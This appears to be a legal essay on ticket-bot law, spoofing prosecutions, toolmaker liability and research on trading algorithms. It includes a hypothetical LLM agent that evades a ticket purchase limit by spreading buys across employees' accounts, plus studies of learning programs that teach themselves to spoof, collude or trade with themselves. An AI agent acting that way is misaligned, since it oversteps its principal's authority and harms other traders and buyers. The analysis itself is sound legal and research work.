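The Act exempts people who create or use software to investigate violations, or to find flaws in ticket sellers' defenses. Research into flaws must advance knowledge of computer security or help develop a security product. Someone who finds a flaw in Ticketmaster's queue and uses it to buy seats for resale would not qualify.

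The exception protects people who create software, although the Act doesn't ban creating or selling it, probably because the wording comes from an earlier bill. The US House of Representatives' *Better On-line Ticket Sales Act of 2016* (2016) would have banned selling software designed mainly to get round ticket limits, and using that software to exceed them. Congress enacted the Senate's version, which drops the ban on selling software but keeps much of the exception's wording. Someone who builds a ticket bot but never buys or sells a ticket is therefore much harder to hold liable under the final Act.

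The law covers only public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It does not cover an agent that books the last table at a restaurant or buys a pair of scarce sneakers. State officials and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforce the law. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016* notes that a fan who missed out cannot sue under it.

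The FTC can ask a court for an order to stop, or for civil penalties, which require more proof of what the defendant knew:

| What the FTC seeks | From whom | State of mind it has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| An order to stop circumventing | whoever circumvented the measure | none stated in the Act |
| An order to stop selling | a seller who took part or could control the circumvention | none beyond that role |
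| An order to stop selling | any other seller | knew or should have known where the tickets came from |
| Civil penalties | any of these | actual knowledge, or "knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances" |

The knowledge required in the last row is that the conduct is unfair or deceptive and that the law prohibits it. This is unusual, because ignorance of the law is normally no excuse. The word "implied" makes the test easier to meet, because the FTC can rely on facts from which any sensible broker would have known that the conduct was illegal.

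### The cases of 2021

The FTC brought no case under the Act for four years. In January 2021 it announced settlements with three New York ticket brokers and their owners, who had allegedly bought more than 150,000 tickets. According to the FTC (2021), they used bots to search for and reserve seats, software to hide their internet addresses, and hundreds of fake accounts and credit cards.

| Broker and owner | Penalty | Amount payable | Share payable |
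|---|---|---|---|
| Concert Specials, Steven Ebrani | $16 million | $1,565,527 | 10% |
| Just In Time Tickets, Evan Kohanian | $11.2 million | $1,642,659 | 15% |
| Cartisim, Simon Ebrani | $4.4 million | $499,147 | 11% |
| Total | $31.6 million | $3,707,333 | 12% |

The FTC suspended the rest because the brokers could not afford it, but they would owe the full penalties if they had lied about their finances. The amount they had to pay works out to about $25 a ticket, which a broker might make back on one good resale. The orders named the owners as well as the companies, so an owner couldn't escape by starting a new company. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FTC Announce First Enforcement Actions* adds that they may no longer pay with cards in outsiders' names.

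Earlier penalties had not deterred everyone. Concert Specials was among the brokers that settled with New York State over ticket bots in 2017, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2017).

### The brokers who said they used no bots

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, along with related companies and three executives. According to FTC figures reported in Bloomberg Law's *FTC Sues Reseller That Bypassed Taylor Swift Ticketmaster Limits* (2025), they bought about 380,000 tickets from Ticketmaster for nearly $57 million in just over a year. They resold some of them for about $64 million. The later court ruling gives a much lower count, "more than 107,265" tickets over 14 months.

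The FTC says the brokers created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. Some belonged to friends and relatives, and hundreds came from strangers. They allegedly used thousands of credit card numbers and hid behind many internet addresses. They also had hundreds of SIM cards in devices called SIM boxes, which hold many at once. To a seller that texts a code to each buyer's phone, these would look like hundreds of separate phones.

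For one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas in March 2023, the brokers allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets. The limit was six tickets, and the accounts averaged 5.6 each, so Ticketmaster would have had to link them to notice anything wrong. For a Springsteen concert that September, the brokers allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets. The limit there was four, but the accounts averaged about 5.5, so some must have exceeded it individually, which is harder to explain if Ticketmaster was enforcing the limit on each account.

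The brokers asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly arguing that they did not use bots. They said Congress had been thinking of software when it passed the law, whose short name is the BOTS Act. Chief Judge George Russell rejected this on April 28, 2026, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026). He noted that the operative text does not mention bots and applies to "any person." The same harm can come from a bot, from the people who write its code, or from people working together to do what a bot would do. Two senators, including Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, told him that they had never meant to limit it to bots.

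Russell had good reason for his view. Distinguishing between people and software would achieve little, because a broker could pay people to do the part that the law forbids a program to do, as CAPTCHA farms already show.

The brokers also argued that they hadn't circumvented anything, because Ticketmaster tolerated and even encouraged what they did. Russell replied that the Act applies no matter how vigorously a ticket seller enforces its rules. He left factual questions about Ticketmaster's attitude, the SIM boxes and the multiple accounts for later in the case.

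In describing the FTC's allegations, the judge gives Ticketmaster's purchase policy, which is a written rule, as an example of a security measure. This could cause trouble, because if a written rule is enough, anyone who exceeds a posted limit violates federal law, and the phrase "other technological control" adds very little to the statute. The FTC has a stronger argument if it relies on the checks that Ticketmaster ran on accounts, phones and internet addresses.

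Russell was also brief about penalties. The brokers said they could not have known that a law about bots applied to them, and he answered that the text plainly covers any person. But a clear text doesn't show what the brokers knew, so the FTC's allegations are a better answer. The FTC alleged that the brokers kept track of the Act's enforcement and that vendors had warned them about it. One of the executives, Taylor Kurth, had also signed a consent decree with Washington State in 2018 over software that evaded Ticketmaster's controls.

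The brokers had sued the FTC before it sued them, arguing that its use of the Act is unconstitutional. Russell let that suit continue as well. In May 2026 the FTC asked him to reconsider, saying he had overlooked its main argument, according to Law360's timeline of the case, *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC et al*.

The FTC has since pursued other brokers. In July, the Georgia firm Elite Events and Tickets agreed to pay $300,000 (Sicurella, 2026, *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*). In October, the government sued the San Diego broker REPS & Company over 18.5 million tickets, including 7,624 for a single Beyoncé show (Stereogum, 2026, *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets*). REPS allegedly used thousands of accounts to get round purchase limits at more than 83,000 events (ROMBO Magazine, 2026, *Justice Department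 Sues San Diego Ticket Broker Over 18.5 Million Tickets*).

### When the platform looks the other way

The FTC has also sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. Its September 2025 complaint alleges that Ticketmaster knew brokers were getting round its purchase limits and let them, because it collects fees when a broker buys a ticket and again when the broker resells it on Ticketmaster's site. The complaint quotes an executive as writing that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy." It also says an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts. A judge has ruled that Ticketmaster must face the suit, as Houghton (2026) reported in September in *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*.

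The ban on selling fits Ticketmaster better than the ban on circumvention, since Ticketmaster can hardly circumvent its own controls. If it helps brokers sell tickets that it knows they got by circumventing those controls, it could be liable alongside them. It may argue that it isn't the seller, because the brokers own the tickets by then.

The FTC's two positions are hard to reconcile. It says in its case against Key Investment Group that the brokers got past Ticketmaster's defenses, but in its case against Ticketmaster it says that the company let brokers get past them. This would have been a problem for the FTC under the House bill, which defined circumvention as bypassing a measure "without the authority" of the ticketing system's operator. The enacted law doesn't define circumvention, but brokers can still argue that bypassing a control with its owner's permission doesn't count.

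Open permission should probably be a defense. If Ticketmaster announced that licensed brokers could buy 50 seats, a broker who bought 50 would be within the posted limit. Quiet tolerance is different, because fans still see a limit of four and face the checks that enforce it. Quiet tolerance might still affect penalties, since a broker whom Ticketmaster had encouraged could more plausibly claim not to have known the purchases were illegal.

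### Hunter and Smith

British prosecutors got much heavier sentences under the general law of fraud. Peter Hunter and David Smith ran a business that used bots and at least 97 names to buy tickets, and resold about £4 million worth for about £10.8 million. In February 2020 a jury in Leeds convicted them of fraudulent trading, and the judge sentenced Hunter to four years in prison and Smith to two and a half. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in 2021.

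The prosecution said the defendants had deceived both ticket sellers and fans. They lied to the sellers about who was buying, and they failed to warn fans that an event's organizer could cancel a resold ticket. They also advertised seats they did not yet own. Wiseguy's owners, who got probation, had misled ticket sellers in much the same way, but the British case put more emphasis on the fans who ended up with the tickets.

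Fraud charges fit cases like these because the defendants invented the names and knew they were false. Fraud would be harder to prove if an LLM agent had made up the names, because the prosecution would have to show that the agent's operator was dishonest and not just careless. The FTC does not have to prove dishonesty to enforce the BOTS Act.

Since 2018 Britain has also had an offense aimed at ticket bots. It applies to people who use ticket-buying software intending to exceed the purchase limit for financial gain. Key Investment Group's defense might have worked in Britain, at least for any tickets its staff did buy by hand. A fan who uses a bot to get a friend a fifth ticket at cost commits no offense under the British law, but the American law has no exception for people who aren't trying to make money.

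### Banning the act when software makes the choices

The two Prestige injunctions show why it helps to ban an act rather than a technology. The 2018 order against Fast Software and the 2019 final judgment against Prestige both forbid programs that buy tickets faster than a person can. The 2019 judgment separately forbids circumventing controls, in words taken almost directly from the BOTS Act. An LLM agent that reads screenshots and clicks one button at a time may well be slower than a person. If so, the speed rule would not cover it, but the circumvention rule would still apply if the agent got past a purchase limit.

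An agent that waits in the queue and buys two seats within the limit causes none of the harm Congress was worried about, but it might still break the law by solving a CAPTCHA. Ticketmaster would say that the CAPTCHA helps to enforce its limits, and the agent has got past a test meant to keep programs out. The Act doesn't expressly make exceeding a limit a condition of liability. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the agent defeated the purpose of the control, but the text doesn't clearly require that.

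This gives ticket sellers a good deal of power, because their own controls determine what is illegal. Key Investment Group warned that under the FTC's reading anyone who uses more than one account could be breaking federal law, Business2Community reported. That is exaggerated for someone who has two accounts and stays within the limit, but closer to the truth for parents who use both of their accounts to buy five seats when the limit is four. Their main protections are the knowledge requirement for penalties and the FTC's lack of interest in such families.

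Suppose a small reseller tells an LLM agent to buy 20 good seats for a concert, then goes to bed. The site's limit is four tickets. The agent has access to the reseller's account and those of four employees, and it spreads the purchases across all five to avoid the site's automatic block. The reseller never mentioned the limit or the accounts.

The agent is not a "person," so a court would have to decide who circumvented the purchase limit. Russell's reference to the people behind a bot's code suggests looking for a human, but no human wrote this agent's plan. The reseller is the obvious candidate because it set the agent to work and supplied the accounts. It could reply that circumventing a limit means getting round it on purpose. The Act states no mental requirement, and no appeals court appears to have settled the question.

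The ban on selling avoids most of this difficulty. The reseller has to offer the tickets for sale before making any money, and by then anyone who looked at the order confirmations would see that the agent had bought 20 tickets in five names, despite a posted limit of four. The reseller should have known this, even if the purchase came as a surprise. The reseller also had the ability to control the agent, which is enough by itself under the other half of the clause, provided that a court accepts that the agent's purchases violated the Act.

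In *Quoine* the judges had to consider what a programmer knew before the trades, because nobody was watching when they happened. Under the BOTS Act, a court can consider what the reseller could have learned after the agent bought the tickets. It could still do so if the agent also listed them for sale overnight, because "should have known" is a standard of reasonable care, and a reseller can't meet that standard by arranging never to check.

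Penalties are less certain, because the FTC would also have to show actual or implied knowledge that the conduct was illegal. A professional reseller will find it hard to deny knowing about a law that governs the trade, especially after a warning. An ordinary fan whose agent did the same thing, but who kept the tickets, would have a stronger defence, because the ban on selling wouldn't apply and the fan may never have heard of the BOTS Act.

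## Spoofing algorithms: proving intent when a program places the orders

Under the BOTS Act, the FTC can stop a ticket broker without showing what the broker was thinking, but a spoofing case requires proof of intent. Placing a large order on an exchange is legal, and so is cancelling it a fraction of a second later. Doing both is a crime only if the trader meant to cancel from the start. When a program places and cancels the orders, prosecutors have to prove that a person had that intent.

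### One spoofing cycle in numbers

An exchange keeps a list of unfilled orders, called an order book. Each entry is a limit order, which states a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. Bids to buy wait on one side and offers to sell on the other, with the best prices first. A trader who doesn't want to wait can send a market order, which trades immediately at the best price available. Traders can see how much is waiting at each price, but not who placed it.

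Traders treat a lopsided order book as a hint about where the price is heading. *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, a 2023 working paper by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, measured the effect on Nasdaq. When the best bid for Apple shares was at least twice the size of the best offer, market orders to buy arrived about once every two seconds, nearly nine times as often as when the book leaned the other way. Those orders were smaller, so the number of shares bought rose less, by a factor of almost four. Someone who can make the bid side look larger can therefore sell more easily or at a better price.

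The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), in which the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld Coscia's conviction, follows his program through one trade in copper futures. It first sold contracts slightly above the market price, then bought the same number back for less:

| | Small order | Large orders on the other side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | sell 5 at 32755 | buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 | sold 5 at 32755 |
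| Buying back | buy 5 at 32750 | sell 184 in total, at 32770, then 32765 | bought 5 at 32750 and cancelled the large orders |

Copper prices moved in steps of five units, and Coscia gained one step on each of five contracts. The cycle took about two-thirds of a second. To complete it, he offered to sell 184 contracts, almost 37 times the five he was really trading. If somebody had bought them all, he would have been stuck with a large position he didn't want.

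The programs repeated this tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011. They placed more than 450,000 large orders and earned $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order. Other traders lost money as a result. A witness from the trading firm Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, and Alexander Gerko of XTX Markets thought his firm had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars."

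### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

Congress banned spoofing in 2010. The law covers any conduct that traders commonly call spoofing, or that has the same character, and describes it in parentheses as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution. Coscia argued that the parenthetical was only an example and that the law was too vague to enforce, but the court disagreed. Prosecutors had to prove that when he placed the large orders, he already intended to cancel them, but they did not have to show that he had moved the market.

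The best evidence came from Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs. Park testified that they were meant to keep anyone from filling the large orders, and that they cancelled those orders in any of three circumstances:

- A set time had passed, usually a matter of milliseconds.
- Someone had filled part of the large orders.
- Someone had completely filled the small order.

Coscia's program cancelled the rest of a large order once part of it had filled, and this looks like the most damaging evidence against him. A trader who wants to sell 50 contracts and has sold ten is normally pleased and leaves the other 40 on offer. Coscia had not set this cancellation rule for his small orders, and when CFTC lawyers asked why, he answered, "[t]hat's just how it was programmed." At trial he said that the rule reduced his risk and that he had thought this was common sense.

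Park also remembered Coscia's instructions. Coscia asked for something that worked like a decoy and wanted the large orders "[u]sed to pump [the] market," which Park understood to mean getting a reaction from other firms' algorithms. Park was only a witness, but Jitesh Thakkar, who wrote software for a different spoofer, later became a defendant.

The trading records matched Park's account:

| Coscia's large orders | Share | Compared with |
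|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
| Open for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

John Redman, a compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange, explained that most traders place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader Redman's team examined in that period who canceled large orders at a completely different rate from small ones. His average order was also about 16 times the size of his average trade, while for other traders the ratio ranged from 0.9 to 2.6.

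Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone could trade against them, and other traders did so thousands of times. But a real order can still mislead people about how much somebody wants to sell, and the Seventh Circuit replied that his argument "confuses illusory orders with an illusion of market movement."

Automation made this case easier to prove because the decision to cancel was already written into Coscia's program, whereas a trader who cancels by hand can claim to have changed their mind.

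### Honest traders cancel orders too

Coscia also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Many are market makers, who earn the small difference between their buying price and their higher selling price. They have to withdraw their quotes whenever the market moves, or somebody will trade against an outdated price. A high cancellation rate therefore proves very little by itself.

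The court answered that legitimate orders are cancelled only if something happens after the trader places them. It gave the example of a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange cancels unless someone fills all of it immediately. A spoofer, by contrast, never wants the order filled.

That distinction isn't clear-cut, because Coscia's program also cancelled on conditions and a few of his large orders did trade. It may be more useful to ask what the trader hoped for. Someone who sends a fill-or-kill order hopes for a fill. A market maker who withdraws a quote because the price has moved would have been happy with a fill a second earlier. Coscia's program withdrew orders because someone had started to fill them, and it's hard to think of an honest reason to do that so consistently.

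Prosecutors have a harder time proving intent when nobody has written the conditions down. They accused Andre Flotron, who traded precious metals futures for the bank UBS, of spoofing by hand. They had his trading records and testimony from people who had worked with him, but no program to examine. A Connecticut jury acquitted him in April 2018. The verdict is a poor test of the spoofing law because a judge had already dismissed every charge except conspiracy, since prosecutors had brought the others in the wrong place. The jury may have doubted that Flotron had an agreement with anyone.

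### Programs that learn to spoof

When a program learns to trade, prosecutors can be worse off than they were with Flotron, because there may be no guilty person. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an honest developer could accidentally produce a program that spoofs.

The simulated market had 1,000 ordinary traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book. Byrd added a program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Such a program tries different actions, keeps a running estimate of the profit each one leads to in each situation, and increasingly picks the actions with the highest estimates. Byrd's program could buy, sell, leave a bid slightly below the market, cancel or refresh its bids, or do nothing. Its reward was trading profit minus a small charge for every request to the exchange, and Byrd gave it no instructions about spoofing.

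Byrd compared it with programs that followed fixed rules and with a learner that could buy and sell but not leave or cancel bids. A separate detector, trained on a spoofing program that Byrd had written, scored how much each one's behavior looked like spoofing:

| Program | Average daily profit | Detector score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
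| Learner that could not leave or cancel bids | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learner with every action available | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Same learner, with rewards cut for apparent spoofing | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Same learner, with the detector screening its actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted learner's profit depended on the size of its bids and reached almost $121,000 a day at one size. Most of the money came from the fast traders, as it did with the spoofing rules. The learner occasionally lost heavily, and Byrd thinks this happened when other traders filled bids it would have cancelled.

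These numbers are weak evidence about profits in a real market. The fast traders reacted to the order book because Byrd had built them to, and the detector recognized only the kind of spoofing it had been trained on. The experiment shows that a sequence of lawful actions can add up to spoofing without anyone choosing the sequence. But a person chose the list of available actions, and the learner that couldn't leave bids in the book never spoofed.

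Cartea and colleagues asked a more general question: when is spoofing the best strategy for any learning algorithm that makes markets? Their algorithm sees only how many shares it holds and how far the book leans. They measure the lean as

(shares at the best bid − shares at the best offer) ÷ (shares at both).

If 100 shares are waiting on each side, the lean is zero. An added order to sell 300 changes it to (100 − 400) ÷ 500, or −0.6. Anything below −1/3 counts as sell-heavy, and a limit order to buy is then easier to fill because other traders rush to sell.

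If someone fills the misleading order, the algorithm is left holding a larger position than intended, so spoofing is worthwhile only if the developer has set a low enough penalty for holding shares. Using Nasdaq data from April 2023, Cartea and colleagues found a range of penalties at which an algorithm would learn to spoof in each of the six stocks they studied, including Apple and Tesla. They calculated the best strategy from how often traders had filled orders in that market, without running an algorithm there, and their main result assumes that one large order is enough to tilt the order book. They also found that two algorithms learning at the same time could coordinate their spoofing.

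In one of their results, the algorithm sometimes does better if another trader fills the misleading order, because the lean it has created makes it easy to sell the shares again at a profit. A person who planned this would be misleading the market without intending to cancel, so the US statute's definition of spoofing might not cover it. A later version of the work, *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025), uses the broader term "quote-based manipulation" and treats spoofing as the special case in which the trader would prefer that the order not be filled.

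A program can also learn to manipulate prices with orders that it lets other traders fill. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained one in a simulated market where many small purchases raised the price more than a single large one. The program had to begin and end each run of 21 steps with no shares. After 500 training runs, it settled on buying for 20 steps and selling everything in the last. In 1,000 tests with moderate price swings, this made a small but statistically significant profit. With large swings, the profit was indistinguishable from luck. The reward formula helped the program find this strategy by favoring buying, and changing a sign in the formula made it sell first instead. The anti-spoofing law would not apply to this strategy because it involved no cancelled orders.

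The evidence on language models is more reassuring so far. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models lawful tasks in a simulated market, and neither set off a spoofing alert. The only alerts were for models trading with themselves, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 did in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls or a reminder about conduct. Training a language model on trading profits, as Byrd did with a much simpler program, might give a different result.

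*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), which proposes using AI agents to supervise AI traders, overstates the evidence when it concludes from earlier experiments that spoofing by trading agents "arises often." Those experiments took place in simulators, and some were designed to produce a spoofer. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of LLM trading agents, notes that few studies have examined agents trading with each other in a live market.

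### Trading programs that stop competing

Several programs can also hurt other investors by competing too little with one another. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that all know what an asset is really worth. If one trades aggressively on that knowledge, it earns more for a while, but the price quickly adjusts and leaves less for everybody, so a cartel would agree to trade cautiously. The simulated traders were Q-learning programs that could not communicate. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each type of market, each lasting until no program had changed its strategy for a million periods. On average the programs earned more than competing traders would, though less than a perfect cartel.

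The programs learned to collude in two ways. The first was punishment, which they learned in markets with little random trading and many investors who ignored the asset's true value. If the price moved too far from its usual level, all the programs began trading aggressively, which cut their profits and so discouraged any of them from deviating. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence."

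They call the other way "artificial stupidity." In a noisy market, an aggressive order sometimes loses a lot of money through bad luck. The program then gives that action a low estimated value and stops trying it, so the estimate stays too low. If the order profits through good luck instead, the program keeps using it until later results bring the estimate back down. Over millions of periods, all the programs become more cautious, and they all earn more as a result.

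Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion," asking how there could be a secret agreement without an agreement. The objection is legally fair, because US antitrust law on cartels depends on an agreement, but investors on the other side of the trades lose the same money whether or not the conduct is called collusion.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, devised a test for the source of such profits. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared its rival's behavior in the two versions. If the programs were enforcing a cartel, the rival should punish the cheat. In their main trading experiment, Q-learning programs had moved 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, yet the rival never reacted and cheating was profitable. The programs' high profits came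 from the bias that Dou and colleagues had called stupidity.

Language models gave similar results. A small model trained against copies of itself earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, as much as a cartel would earn, but it ignored its rival and traded the same way when it was alone. In a separate price-setting game, Tran and Yu tested nine prompted models, and only one punished a rival that cheated. Most of the models that wrote about price wars in their notes never started one.

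LLM agents seem to come closer to ordinary collusion when they can communicate. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) describes a simulated market in which some sellers could message each other. According to the survey of trading agents, those sellers colluded much more than the others. They colluded less under regulatory oversight and more when an authority figure pressed them to. Such messages would at least give a court something that looks like an agreement.

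### US and EU law on unintended manipulation

An American firm whose program taught itself to spoof has probably not broken the anti-spoofing law if nobody at the firm knew. Byrd notes that, under the CFTC's guidance, "reckless trading, practices, or conduct will not constitute a 'spoofing' violation." The statute's wording supports that view, because Congress expressly included reckless behavior in a neighboring clause about disrupting trading at the close of the market but left it out of the spoofing clause.

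Another CFTC rule, against manipulative and deceptive schemes, does cover recklessness. A firm that saw the danger and ignored it could be liable under that rule. Carelessness alone would not be enough, although the rules on trading controls may still apply.

Intent becomes easier to prove once somebody at the firm looks at the results. Suppose a program like Byrd's starts spoofing on Monday. By Friday, a report at the firm shows that other traders have filled most of the program's small sell orders and almost none of its large bids. If the head of trading reads the report and leaves the program running, prosecutors can argue that the firm now intends the cancellations. A jury may infer intent from knowledge, though the two are not quite the same. In *Quoine*, the court looked at what the programmer knew up to the moment of the trade. A spoofing program trades thousands of times a day, so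 somebody at the firm may know more by the time of the later trades.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which took effect in 2016, defines manipulation partly by its effect on the market. Placing an order is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and this part of the definition does not require intent. The regulation specifically mentions cancelled orders and algorithmic trading. A trader can escape liability by establishing that the order had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice that the regulator had formally accepted, but regulators have accepted very few such practices.

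A regulator in the EU could therefore fine the firm for what its program did on Monday. The maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher. A prison sentence would require a criminal conviction, and the EU's companion directive obliges member states to make manipulation a crime only when it is serious and intentional.

England's High Court reached a similar result in 2015, under rules that came before the regulation. In a case against Da Vinci Invest, whose traders had placed and cancelled layers of orders in London-listed shares, the judge held that the Financial Conduct Authority did not have to prove that the traders meant to mislead anyone. The case involved human traders, but the rule could easily extend to a learning program because the court assessed the orders rather than anyone's state of mind.

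### Four replacements for the intent test

Legal scholar Gregory Scopino warned in 2015 that intent-based rules would be hard to apply to automated trading systems, and Alessio Azzutti and co-authors made a similar point about machine learning in 2021. Also in 2021, Gina-Gail Fletcher argued that the US approach weakens deterrence, because a program cannot legally form an intention and the intention of the person behind it is often almost impossible to prove. Each of the four main ways to change the test would catch some people it probably shouldn't or miss some that it should.

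Replacing intent with **recklessness** would be the smallest change. Regulators would have to show that the firm knew of the risk, which professional firms can hardly deny, since the OECD and the Dutch financial regulator have both warned about it. But people who know less could avoid liability more easily. An amateur who asks an LLM agent to get the best price for some shares may not know that spoofing exists.

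A negligence standard would catch firms that should have known better. A careful firm might test its program in a simulator, limit the size of its orders, or use a detector as Byrd did. Byrd's screened programs kept only about a third of the unrestricted learner's profit, but much of the rest came from misleading other traders. A detector also finds only what it has been trained to recognize, and it's hard to decide how much testing is enough. Yesha Yadav argued in 2016 that trading programs will make some errors even when firms are careful, which makes it hard to say what reasonable care requires. She didn't think strict liability solved the problem either, because it makes firms pay for errors that no amount of care would have prevented.

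The EU judges spoofing by its effect, which avoids the argument about what anyone knew. This works best when the pattern is as extreme as Coscia's. In less extreme cases, the trader's purpose tends to matter again. Suppose a pension fund bids for 100,000 shares and cancels when bad news arrives. For a few minutes other traders see a large bid, and some may pay more because of it. It would be strange to call that bid a false signal, because the fund did want the shares. An order misleads people about demand only if there was no real demand behind it, and with a human trader that depends largely on intent.

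The effect test can also be harsh on an LLM agent's user. If the agent props up the price of a thinly traded stock with bids it then cancels, the user may legally be the person who placed the orders, even though they asked only for a good price.

**Presuming intent** would put the burden on the firm to offer an innocent explanation once a regulator had shown the typical pattern, in which small orders trade and large orders on the other side of the market almost never do. EU insider dealing law already has a similar rule. The EU's top court held in 2009 that an insider who trades while holding inside information is presumed to have used it, unless the insider can show otherwise. American prosecutors couldn't rely on such a presumption, because the Supreme Court held in 1979 that a judge may not tell a criminal jury to presume intent, so it would have to be limited to fines and trading bans.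 It would also be hard on firms that cannot explain what their models do, but that may be a good reason to adopt it, since those firms would then have to keep better records.

A firm could answer the presumption, and a regulator could test that answer, with a version of Tran and Yu's experiment. They would copy the program and the market as they were when the program placed a large order, have someone start filling that order in the copy, and see what the program did. If it reliably withdrew the rest of that order and left its small orders alone, it would be behaving as Park said Coscia's program did. This test wouldn't depend on the reasons a language model gives for its trades.

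The experiment would need many repetitions for an LLM agent, because the same model can respond differently to the same situation. When Tran and Yu ran two identical copies of a model without forcing either to cheat, the copies gave matching answers 94 to 98% of the time if they ran on the researchers' own machines, but only 23 to 45% of the time if they ran on OpenAI's servers. A regulator would also need the exact version of the model that made the trade, and the company that ran it may have replaced it by then.

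## Toolmakers: when the maker of a bot answers for its customers

In 2018 US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar over software that his company had built for a spoofer, although they had never charged Coscia's programmer, Jeremiah Park. Both men had written software that a trader ordered, and neither traded with it. According to Perkins Coie's *Bellwether Spoofing Case Goes to Trial in Chicago* (2019), prosecutors justified the difference by saying that Park hadn't known what Coscia was planning.

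Claims against toolmakers in the United States mostly rest on one of these grounds:

- The toolmaker encouraged customers to break the law, for example in its advertising. Lawyers call this inducement.
- The toolmaker knew of a customer's wrong and gave substantial help, which is aiding and abetting.
- The toolmaker profited from the wrong and had the power to stop it, but didn't. This is vicarious liability.
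- A statute bans supplying the tool, so the toolmaker breaks the law by selling it.

The main statute of the last kind is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It bans trafficking in tools for getting past technical controls on access to copyrighted works. The ban covers a tool if its maker designed it mainly for that purpose or marketed it that way, or if it has little other commercial use.

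### Ticketmaster v. RMG

In 2007, Ticketmaster sued RMG Technologies, which sold software to ticket brokers, in Los Angeles. RMG's president, Cipriano Garibay, said that its Ticket Broker Acquisition Tool was just a web browser, like Internet Explorer, and needed a person to operate it. He also claimed not to know what Ticketmaster's terms meant by an "automated device," since every computer is partly automated.

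Judge Audrey Collins called this "specious." The evidence in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2007) supports her. Chris Kovach, a broker and former client, testified that RMG's software gave him automated "workers," sometimes more than a hundred at once. They searched for tickets that matched his settings and alerted him to any they found. Another client, Thomas Prior, made more than 600,000 requests in one day, or about seven a second. Ticketmaster's terms allowed one every three seconds.

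A computer consultant explained that the program, unlike a browser, generated requests by itself, though a person might have to set it up first. An LLM agent would also be an automated device by that standard, even if it is built into a browser, as Perplexity's is.

The two companies also disagreed about whose computers ran the program. Ticketmaster said that brokers logged in to RMG's website and used software that stayed on RMG's machines. Garibay denied that RMG had ever run the program for a client. There was some evidence for each account. Prior's requests came from internet addresses registered to RMG, but the consultant had studied files that RMG had put on Kovach's own computer. Collins did not decide the question, because she thought RMG would be liable for helping its clients even if they ran everything themselves.

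She granted the preliminary injunction after going through Ticketmaster's claims:

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | Ticketmaster likely to win | RMG must have visited the site to build and test its program, and copied pages by doing so |
| Contributory copyright infringement | Likely to win | RMG designed and advertised the program to give clients unauthorized access |
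| Trafficking under the DMCA | Likely to win | The CAPTCHA kept programs away from copyrighted purchase pages |
| Breach of contract | Likely to win | RMG knew the site's terms, used the site and broke them |
| CFAA | No basis for an injunction | Ticketmaster had put no figure on the loss that RMG caused |
| California's anti-hacking law | Not decided | The other claims were enough |

The contract ruling matters for toolmakers that have never knowingly signed anything. Collins inferred that RMG's staff must have used the site, which made RMG a visitor in its own right. Nobody had seen them on it, but Collins reasoned that they could not have built a ticket-buying program without trying it out.

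The copyright rulings are harder to defend. A computer stores a temporary copy of any page it displays, and Collins treated Ticketmaster's terms as a license to make that copy, so anyone who broke the terms exceeded the license and infringed. Goldman (2007), in *Ticketmaster Wins Big Injunction in Hannah Montana Case*, complained that this effectively makes web browsing an infringement. He also noticed a gap in the case for inducement. RMG had advertised "stealth technology" that would hide brokers' internet addresses and keep Ticketmaster from ever blocking them, which encouraged customers to evade blocks but had nothing to do with copying.

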